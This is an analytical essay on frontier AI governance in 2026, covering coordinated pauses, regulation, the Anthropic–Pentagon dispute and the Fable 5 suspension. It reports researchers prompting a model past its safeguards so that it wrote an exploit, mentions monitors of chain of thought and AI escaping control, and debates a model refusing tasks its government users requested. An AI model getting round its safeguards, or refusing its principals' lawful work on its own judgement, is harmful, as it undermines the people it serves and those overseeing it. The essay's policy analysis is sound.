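Competition makes other decisions hard for any company to get right, such as how soon to use a new model to build its successor. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained of having to make major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. A rule that binds every company puts each one at less of a disadvantage than being cautious alone would, because no rival gains from the delay.

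A government may also know things that a developer doesn't. An intelligence agency may have learned that foreign spies are inside a developer's network, and a weapons laboratory may be able to tell from classified research whether a model's instructions for making a weapon would work. The developer can still make the decision if the government can share such facts safely, but otherwise someone who has seen them should make it.

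Requiring a regulator's approval reduces the unilateralist's curse, even though regulators make mistakes too. In the earlier example, at least one of five developers takes the harmful step 58% of the time. Suppose the step also needs approval from a regulator whose judgement is independent and as good as one developer's. The regulator wrongly approves it 16% of the time, so the step goes ahead only about 9% of the time (58% × 16%). But the regulator also blocks 16% of steps that are as beneficial as this one is harmful, and nearly all of those would have gone ahead without it. Requiring approval is still worthwhile for releasing a dangerous model's weights, but probably not for a routine update.

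The regulator's approval should be an extra condition for proceeding, but it should never oblige a developer to proceed. The developer should remain free to delay an approved model and to stop a training run at once in an emergency. It should also remain liable for carelessness. In a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from being sued.

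Developers can settle technical questions among themselves, such as how to measure a capability, but a public authority should decide how much danger a hospital's patients must bear.

### How developers could pause together

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed a five-step scheme in which a dangerous test result at one developer would stop related work at every participating developer.

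1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to make weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models.
3. The developer, or an auditor that works with several companies, notifies the other developers, which pause their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
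5. Developers resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

Besides pausing training, developers hold back the release of similar models, restrict access to those already on sale and stop publishing research that would help others build them. Alaga and Schuett add that participants shouldn't publish the weights of frontier models at all. They regard the scheme as very intrusive and would reserve it for dangers that couldn't be remedied afterward.

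They don't define which results count as a failure or which models count as similar. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but experts can agree on this more easily when "sufficiently" is undefined.

The definition matters because one failed test stops everyone. Suppose five developers each test four harmless models a year, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The industry then has a 64% chance of at least one needless pause a year. If an independent evaluator repeats every failed test and its errors are unrelated to the developer's, that chance falls to about 5%. But if each test catches 90% of dangerous models, requiring both to agree catches only 81%. A reasonable compromise would be that the developer stops immediately when its model fails the test, and the others stop once a second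 test confirms the result.

Alaga and Schuett consider enforcing the scheme through public pressure, an agreement among developers, a single auditor that tests everyone's models, or a law that requires both the tests and the pause. Only a law would bind a developer that refused to join.

### The antitrust obstacle

Antitrust law is the main legal obstacle that Alaga and Schuett identify. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law has a similar ban. If five competitors agree not to train or sell certain models, a court may treat them as a cartel restricting supply.

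A good safety reason may not protect an agreement among AI developers from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe structures. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous and left such exceptions to Congress.

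Developers still have some lawful options. Each can decide for itself to pause after a public warning, as long as the companies don't agree to pause together. They can sign separate contracts with an auditor that notifies all its clients of a failed test. Alaga and Schuett think using a third party could avoid some antitrust concerns, although a court might still find that the companies had an agreement if each signed only because it knew the others would. American companies can also describe a planned arrangement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the arrangement.

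A narrow agreement between developers to pause would be easier to defend under antitrust law than a broad one. It should name the dangerous capability, end when the safeguards work, and keep prices, customers and ordinary release dates out of the discussion. A pause required by law would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since the companies would be obeying a statute instead of making a deal.

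### Standards bodies and shared limits

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a standards body for AI modelled on FINRA, the private self-regulator of American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules for its member firms, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA.

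An AI industry body modeled on FINRA could hire specialists faster than a ministry and update its tests more often than a legislature could. But FINRA's power comes largely from compulsory membership and government oversight. An AI body that companies could leave at will would have much less power, and a company whose model had just failed its tests would be the most likely to leave.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits on capability. Developers would commit to not crossing a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One milestone might be developing a successor to the monitors that now read a model's chain of thought. He would set the limits partly by log-perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text.

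The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's scores as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7. If these scores are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token (a word or part of one) a probability of about 37%. That probability is about 47% for the model at 0.76 and would be about 50% at 0.69. A small improvement in prediction can therefore accompany a large change in what a model can do.

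Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose one company's model divides a passage into 1,000 tokens and scores 0.76 per token. If another company's model predicts the whole passage equally well but divides it into 1,300 tokens, it scores about 0.58 and appears to have passed the limit. Measuring per character instead of per token would fix this. OpenAI staff replied that an adjustment would be easy and that they weren't making a specific proposal.

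More seriously, a limit on perplexity could miss years of progress. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that companies would also keep accumulating better methods while they waited at the limit. He would rather cap computing power or delay the use of new models.

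Pachocki concedes several of these weaknesses and wants other measurements alongside perplexity. But he doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). A perplexity limit could prompt developers to examine a new model before training further, but it can't show that a model below the limit is safe.

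### What public authorities can do in December 2026

| Measure | What developers must do | Who checks | Can anyone block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Those with the most powerful models must test them, reduce large-scale risks, secure them and report serious incidents (since 2 August 2025) | The European Commission's AI Office, which has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Yes. The Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market |
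| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days (since 1 January 2026) | The state's emergency office receives reports, and the attorney general can seek fines | No |
| California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Nothing compulsory. Developers could seek certification in return for some protection in lawsuits | Private bodies that the state designates | No, but a body could refuse certification |
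| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours (from 1 January 2027) | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | No |
| White House accord | Set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside evaluator and a board committee (signed 29 September 2026, voluntary) | The company's own team, evaluator and directors | No |

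*Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, published in The Decoder, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency bills that Anthropic backed. Such laws give the public more information and punish companies that hide it, but a developer that discloses a serious risk can still go ahead.

The Commission's power is the strongest in the table, but it applies only to the European market. The Commission can't stop a training run in California, and a developer could keep a model for its own research or sell it elsewhere. The Commission also needs grounds for acting, so a developer doesn't have to wait for approval before each release.

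According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House accord. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could later become law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing.

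The US government can already review some models before release, but only if the developer agrees. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 created this review. The government can also use export controls, as it did with Mythos 5, but those are a national security tool and don't set out what a developer must prove before a release.

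Congress hadn't passed a general law on frontier AI by the end of November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that states had led regulation so far. One proposed federal framework would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, to evaluate models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI couldn't block a release under this framework, and that a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline.

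### Proposals for stronger powers

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, asks for a legal power to "block or deter" dangerous deployments. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, if their developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The difference between blocking and deterring matters greatly for an irreversible act such as releasing a model's weights, because a fine would come after the weights are public. The Decoder reports that developers would also publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator.

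On 30 November, Amodei went further and set out five principles for a law, detailed in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

- Developers would assess risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
- A public agency or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block an unacceptably risky training run, internal use or release.
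- Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help build its successors. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
- An agency could stop the training or deployment of models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

The June proposal focused on deployment. Amodei extends the power to training and internal use, which outsiders see least and existing laws mostly don't cover. He doesn't say where the capability thresholds should be.

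The waiting period would slow development most when AI is improving itself fastest. Suppose a company produces a new generation every 180 days and can't make progress on the next one while it waits. A wait of 60 to 90 days lengthens the cycle to 240 to 270 days, which cuts the pace by 25% to 33%. If automated research shortened the cycle to 30 days, the same wait would cut the pace by 67% to 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models. A company could also avoid the wait through a series of small upgrades, none of them "much more capable" than the last. The law should therefore compare each model with the last one that completed a waiting period.

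In OpenAI's statement of the same day, Altman and Brockman write that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it became too intelligent for people to understand, and that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Yet they ask the companies to agree on the limits. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they give governments no specific role. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) points out that they also don't say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that ignored it. In September, OpenAI had asked governments to set shared safety standards for when development should slow or stop. An agreement among companies could be a step towards a law setting such standards, but if it replaced that law, society would have no part in the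 decision.

The most detailed plan is *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The plan has four options, and the group calls it tentative.

| Option | Rule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves outside customers, so none is left for training | Simple and quick to impose | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
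| Computing shares | For example, at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes | Auditors can measure it | It gains most of its time early, when time is worth less |
| Older models only | Only models that finished training about nine months earlier may help with AI research | It slows fast, risky progress the most | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
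| Risk limit | For example, less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month | It rewards safer methods as well as delay | Assessors may be wrong or under pressure |

The group suggests starting with the pause and moving to the risk limit as the government becomes more competent, using one of the two middle options in between. Companies would have to publish their safety research, so a company that used the computing power meant for that research to make its models more capable would be sharing the results with its competitors. Auditors therefore wouldn't need to judge whether the research is really about safety.

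The 1% figure is illustrative, and it is alarmingly high. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month, the chance of a catastrophe within 18 months would be about 42%. The group defends a target of this size only by comparing it with a 75% risk at full speed. A government that adopted such a target would have to tell the public how much risk it was permitting.

### Objections to public control

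Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, has warned that large AI companies could capture their regulator. They have the specialists and the money, and several are already writing standards under the White House accord. Rules that only a rich company can afford to follow would also protect it from newcomers. Anthropic's thresholds partly address this objection by exempting smaller companies. But the computing power needed to build a dangerous model will probably fall, so an exempt company might eventually build one. Anthropic proposes reviewing the criteria every year and moving towards thresholds based on capability. A regulator should also publish its reasons, stop its staff from moving straight to the companies they inspected, and let researchers and affected groups challenge a rule.

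Governments may also lack the expertise to judge frontier models. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. Anthropic took in more than that per day, on average, in the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz doubts that lawmakers could specify a risk report that Meta or xAI couldn't game, and asks who would decide whether a report was good enough.

Licensed evaluators could do much of the testing, but the agency would still need enough specialists to tell when an evaluator was wrong. The rule for late reviews matters just as much. If developers may go ahead when a review is late, an underfunded agency is powerless, but if every model has to wait, the agency's delays hold up useful releases. It would be better to make only the highest-risk models wait, and to fund reviews with a levy on developers so that the agency's capacity grows with the industry.

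Legislation is slow, as Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027. Even after a law passes, basic questions can remain open. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the United States still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

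The AI Futures Project believes the US government could already require companies to slow down with little preparation. A commenter on its blog replies that no existing law allows this and that passing a new one would take too long. The claim about existing law is hard to answer without naming a statute. The time needed to pass a law is a reason to pass a short one early that lets an agency set and change the numerical requirements. The law could also allow a temporary stop, with a court reviewing it within weeks. But a government able to act that quickly could use the power against a company it disliked. Rules on computing shares carry less of this risk because they apply equally to everyone.

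The last objection is that an American slowdown would help China. The AI Futures Project replies that Chinese companies learn partly from American models, by training on their outputs or stealing their methods, so slower American progress would slow them too. The US government could also tighten its limits if China regulated and relax them if China accelerated. Amodei would combine the rules with controls on chip exports and on China's remote access to data centres.

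These replies work only while the United States is far enough ahead to wait. Two waits of 90 days could use up a six-month lead if Chinese companies didn't slow down. The objection is therefore stronger against a long pause than against one waiting period, and weakest against a ban on publishing dangerous weights, because keeping them private gives foreign rivals less to copy.

### What a developer owes in the meantime

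The lack of a regulator doesn't give a developer the regulator's authority. If a release could do irreversible harm to outsiders and nobody has the standing to approve it, the developer should wait unless waiting would do comparable harm. It can often take a smaller step, such as hosting the model instead of publishing its weights.

For other serious decisions, a developer can use the closest substitute for a joint body or regulator. An American developer can submit a model to the voluntary federal review and promise beforehand to delay the release if the reviewers object. If they do object, the developer should publish the objection and its answer, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

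A developer that discovers a dangerous capability should warn its rivals and the government without waiting for a formal scheme. A factual warning that leaves each company to decide for itself carries much less antitrust risk than a joint promise to stop. Developers could also ask the Justice Department in advance about a narrow agreement.

Anthropic should also support laws that would restrict its own conduct, and say which of its past decisions they would have changed. If Amodei's proposed waiting period had been in force and had begun when Anthropic started using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, the company could not have used the model to improve its successors until at least 25 April, or 25 May if the wait were 90 days. Anthropic could publish what it used the model for during those weeks and how the wait would have set that work back, which would give legislators better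 evidence than a general statement of support.

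## When the developer and the government disagree

A developer that accepts public authority over its most dangerous decisions may still disagree with the government's decisions. The government may demand a use or release that the developer thinks is unsafe, or restrict one that it thinks is safe. The US government made such a demand of Anthropic in February 2026 and imposed such a restriction on it in June.

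A developer has more reason to resist a government demand to allow a use of its model than an order to restrict one. Obeying a mistaken restriction leaves customers without a product for a while, but obeying a mistaken demand may cause irreversible harm to people outside the company. Suppose a use of a model would do harm, and the developer and the government each have an independent 16% chance of wrongly approving it. The use goes ahead about 3% of the time if both must agree, and about 29% of the time if either can insist on it. But requiring both to agree also blocks 29% of the uses that would do as much good as this one would do harm, so whichever side refuses should justify its decision too.

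### Anthropic and the Department of War

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic ruled out using its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a person approving each target. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* describes the Pentagon's position that it must be free to use any technology it acquires for all lawful purposes, without restrictions from vendors.

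By then, US forces depended on Claude. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, reports that they used it in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. In February, Anthropic rejected Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's request to remove the two limits. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. The government had previously used that label only for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The label bars a supplier from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department. Hegseth issued the formal determination four days later.

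The department relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed about almost everything.

| | Federal court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic on four of five claims | 25 September, for the government by two votes to one |
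| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Chance to respond | None before the ban | Prompt notice and an opportunity to contest it |
| Evidence of a risk | None that was credible | "Ample support" |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin relied partly on the department's own memorandum, which cited Anthropic's dealings with the press as the reason for raising the company's risk level. She also found that the risk assessment rested on a misunderstanding of the technology that the company could easily have corrected.

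The Washington majority was more worried about what Claude might do in the field. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had already stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The two sides had also argued over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas operation. Katsas thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage". In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson said Congress had written the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that an American company openly building in safety restrictions was different.

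The appeals ruling leaves Anthropic excluded from the department's systems and contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed rehearing on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court hadn't announced a decision by early December.

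The two sides had not reached an agreement either. On 20 November Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk. He described its restrictions as much wider than the two in the court cases, covering battlefield management and weapons development. Yet Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes in its account of the interview that the Pentagon used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. The department may have had no replacement ready, but its reliance on Claude in a war is hard to reconcile with the claim that Claude was too dangerous to keep.

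### Why Fable 5 went offline for 18 days

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. The researchers' report reached the government.

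At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees, could use either model. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

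Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence when exports might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. But the order applied to foreign nationals from every country, including allies.

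It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can be a "deemed export", but only if the company releases the technology. A Fable 5 user sends prompts and gets answers but never sees the weights or code. The Commerce Department had said in three advisory opinions that remote access to cloud software isn't an export, and a bill to extend the department's authority to remote access was still before Congress.

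The government could argue that a model's answers reveal the model, since a rival can train its own system on enough of them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code of ordinary software from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules don't treat handing over that version as a deemed export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the order exceeded the government's powers.

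Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restrictions on 26 June. The government lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and customers regained access the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model the company tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

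If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. The government's testers at CAISI agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. Officials may have known something they didn't disclose, but Lutnick gave no details of the concern in his letter, so outsiders can't tell.

As with any delay, a longer suspension needed stronger evidence. If a serious bypass would do 100 times as much harm as a day without the model, a 10% chance of one would justify suspending the model for up to ten days of conclusive testing. An 18-day suspension would require at least an 18% chance. The obvious first test was to run the same prompts on weaker models, and the government could have asked for it before the order took effect.

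### The case for refusing

A developer knows better than most customers where its model fails, because it has seen the model misread images, lose track of long tasks or act with too much confidence. If the developer thinks the model would misidentify targets too often, a general's belief that the weapon is ready doesn't make it ready. This knowledge supports Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons much more than its limit on surveillance, because a model might be quite good at sorting through millions of people's messages.

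Conscience supports both limits. People can decline to help with something they think gravely wrong, and a company's staff keep that freedom when the customer is a government. Catholic theologians told the appeals court that Anthropic's position conforms with Catholic teaching, according to Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026). But conscience entitles a company only to withhold its own help, not to stop the government from getting help elsewhere.

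Freedom of contract supports the same conclusion. Anthropic could set its terms, and the Pentagon could reject them and buy from a competitor. Seventeen former national security officials object that the government went further and punished Anthropic for refusing. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they warn that developers won't build safeguards if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation. A developer that expects to lose all its defence-related business over one limit will probably drop it, even if the limit was right.

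### The case for the government

Voters can replace a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary and cut the budget, but voters have no such power over Anthropic's chief executive. If the law permits a military operation, it is fair to ask why a private company should be able to prevent it. After the appeals ruling, Michael wrote that soldiers could be confident that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

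The danger grows with the number of companies that might withdraw over their own moral objections. An operation can depend on satellites, fuel, cloud computing and software from a dozen suppliers. If any of them could withdraw, the least willing would decide whether the operation went ahead, and most citizens might find its objections repellent. Someone who admires Anthropic's limits might still object if a company refused to help defend an ally because its owner sympathised with the invader.

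In an emergency, an officer can break a limit that exists only in a contract and argue about it in court later. But if the developer has trained the model to refuse, the officer may discover during the operation that it won't comply. This risk is the strongest part of Katsas's reasoning, and it applies even to a company with good values.

A private veto is less of a threat when other developers can supply a comparable model. With five possible suppliers, the government would have a 58% chance of finding one that wrongly agrees to a harmful use, as in the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse. One refusal therefore obstructs an elected government less than Michael suggests, and protects the public less than the developer might hope. A veto would be a serious problem if the developer were the only possible supplier and the need were urgent. Congress could then pass a law to compel supply,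 with compensation and a court hearing. An official's power to label the company a security risk is a poor substitute for such a law.

Limiting a government to lawful uses is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Legislators wrote most surveillance law before one model could read everyone's messages, and officials often decide in secret what the law allows. Elections give a government the authority to set policy, but voters can't judge a use they never hear about.

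### Who answers for which decision

Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, distinguishes control by the provider that makes a model from control by the deployer that uses it. The provider sees dangerous capabilities first, so it should have strong authority over whether to release them. The deployer knows the circumstances of each action. If a company's AI agent is about to send documents to an outside law firm, the provider can't know whether the company has approved that firm. Where the model's capabilities and the circumstances of its use both pose serious risks, Wang would require the provider and the deployer to agree.

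Wang writes about businesses, not states, and acknowledges being close to the approval system that the paper favours. The division still helps with the Pentagon's case. The department knows the mission, the rules of engagement and the alternatives, so it should decide whether to use an ordinary planning tool in a particular operation. Autonomous weapons involve both the model's reliability and the mission, so they are a good candidate for requiring both sides to agree. On surveillance, the developer has no special knowledge, so its refusal has to rest on conscience.

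But Wang favours deployers largely because they bear the consequences of their actions. A bank that approves a bad transfer pays for it, but when a government wrongly spies on its citizens or attacks the wrong building, the victims bear the worst of the harm. The argument therefore supports less authority for an army than for a bank, and the rest of the army's authority has to come from elections and law.

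The Fable 5 order raised a different question because the Commerce Department, a public authority rather than a provider or deployer, overruled a provider on whether to release a capability. Wang accepts that governments may impose duties on providers but doesn't say which should prevail when they disagree about a particular model. Like any regulator, a government should be able to block a dangerous release, provided it acts under a law that gives it that power. Anthropic says much the same in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), which asks for a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

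### Standards for saying no

A developer should publish its limits before it signs a contract. The customer can then choose another supplier, and outsiders can see that the developer didn't invent the limits to embarrass a particular politician. The developer should also say which limits it has trained into the model and let the customer test them, so that the customer doesn't first discover a refusal in combat.

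Each limit should specify a prohibited use, such as weapons that attack without human approval, so that most decisions stay with the government. A ban on "irresponsible military use" would let the company judge every operation. The same limits should apply to every customer who might want that use. A company that refuses its own government but supplies an ally or a defence contractor for the same purpose is objecting to the customer rather than the use.

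A court should be able to review the dispute. The developer should put its objections on record, obey a lawful restraint while challenging it, and never secretly weaken the model. Military secrets complicate this, but Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a workable rule that lets the content of a decision record be secret but never its existence.

Finally, the developer should give the customer time to move to another system. It could keep the permitted uses running for perhaps six months, but it should not allow the forbidden use during that time.

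A government that restrains a developer should meet the same standards, because it too is saying no to something that others want.

| Standard | Anthropic's refusal | The Fable 5 order |
|---|---|---|
| Published in advance | Mostly. The limits were in its terms, but the sides disagreed about what the contract covered | No. A private letter and no published threshold |
| Narrow | Yes if it covered two uses; much less so if Michael's description is right | Two models, but foreign nationals from every country |
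| Applied alike | Hard to judge, since few customers want either use | No. One company, although rivals' models could do the same |
| Open to court review | Yes, in two courts | Partly. A customer sued, but only after the order took effect |
| Orderly exit | Largely. The Pentagon went on using Claude during a war | No. Access ended the same day |

Anthropic's refusal meets the standards fairly well, but the company should settle the question of scope by publishing the exact terms it offered the Pentagon. The Pentagon was entitled to stop buying Claude, but it hasn't shown why a disagreement that both sides conducted openly called for a measure designed for use against saboteurs.

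An emergency could excuse some of the order's failings, since officials can't give a month's notice of an attack they expect tomorrow. They could still state publicly what kind of evidence would trigger a suspension. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none needed to. A second agency might have asked whether older models could do the same thing.

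Anthropic is now drafting a severity score for such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score would measure how much a bypass adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If the government published a score above which it would suspend any developer's model, a company could test its model against that threshold before release. The bypass in the Amazon report would probably have scored low on the first measure, because weaker models could already do the same work.

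## Four decisions of 2026 held against the standards

Anthropic's proposed severity score would cover only bypasses of a model's safeguards. An outsider can judge a whole decision, whether a release or a pause, by asking the same six questions each time.

1. What kind of act was it, and could anyone undo it? Publishing a model's weights needs far stronger support than a short delay.
2. Which argument justified acting alone? A developer that appeals to what its rivals would do needs evidence about those rivals.
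3. What evidence did the developer publish? It should cover the claim, the risk the developer accepted and the findings that would have changed its mind.
4. Who decided, and who could overrule them? Someone with no stake in the launch should have been able to take an objection to the board.
5. Who outside the company checked? Their access, their time and their freedom to publish all matter.
6. What would end or reverse the decision? The developer should have named the test beforehand.

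An act that is harder to undo needs better answers to the other questions. None of the four decisions below involved publishing weights, so none has to meet the strictest standard. But two of them put models that their makers considered dangerous into general use.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic started using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April, giving access only to partners that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. On 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Anthropic said it had been waiting for safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

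Keeping Mythos Preview from the public was the easiest part to justify. Anthropic could lift the restriction at any time, and a well-founded suspicion is enough to justify a reversible act. Anthropic had stronger evidence than that, because the model had found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The delay also gave the partners about six months before a Chinese model, by Anthropic's account, came close to matching Mythos.

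Amodei thinks the wait used up a good part of the company's lead. For 105 days, only the company and its partners could use the model, and the public had nothing like it. Some of those days don't count as restraint, because any new model needs some weeks of testing.

Limited access also worked less well than it sounds. Tech Trenches, a blog that is highly critical of Anthropic, reports that an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic had around 50 partner organisations, so a leak was likely even if each was careful. If each has a 2% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. A developer that relies on limited access should expect a leak and monitor its partners' accounts as closely as it would the public's.

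Critics mainly object that calling a product dangerous is good advertising. Tech Trenches traces the habit to 2019, when OpenAI described GPT-2, a model built by a research team Amodei led, as too dangerous to release in full. But Anthropic's partners could check its claims about Mythos Preview, because a company that receives a report of a flaw soon finds out whether the flaw is real. Some partners had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic, but that wouldn't lead them to repair flaws that didn't exist.

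The public release of Fable 5 was reasonable for a hosted model, though Anthropic could have prepared the case for it better. The company had said what kind of safeguard it was waiting for, but not how well it had to work. When the Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguard within days, outsiders had no agreed threshold for judging the failure. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would have been more useful if the company had run it on likely bypasses before the release, instead of after the government cut off access.

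The six weeks of internal use have the weakest public justification. Anthropic held its 24-hour review first, but outsiders learned of the model only 42 days later. By then, staff could have used it to write code or generate training data for its successors. Withholding the model from customers did not reduce that risk.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework reserves its Critical rating for models that could open unprecedented routes to severe harm. On 7 August 2026, the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level in cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, called the evidence preliminary and described the company's response, which included securing its research environments, monitoring more of its models' chains of thought and doing more alignment research.

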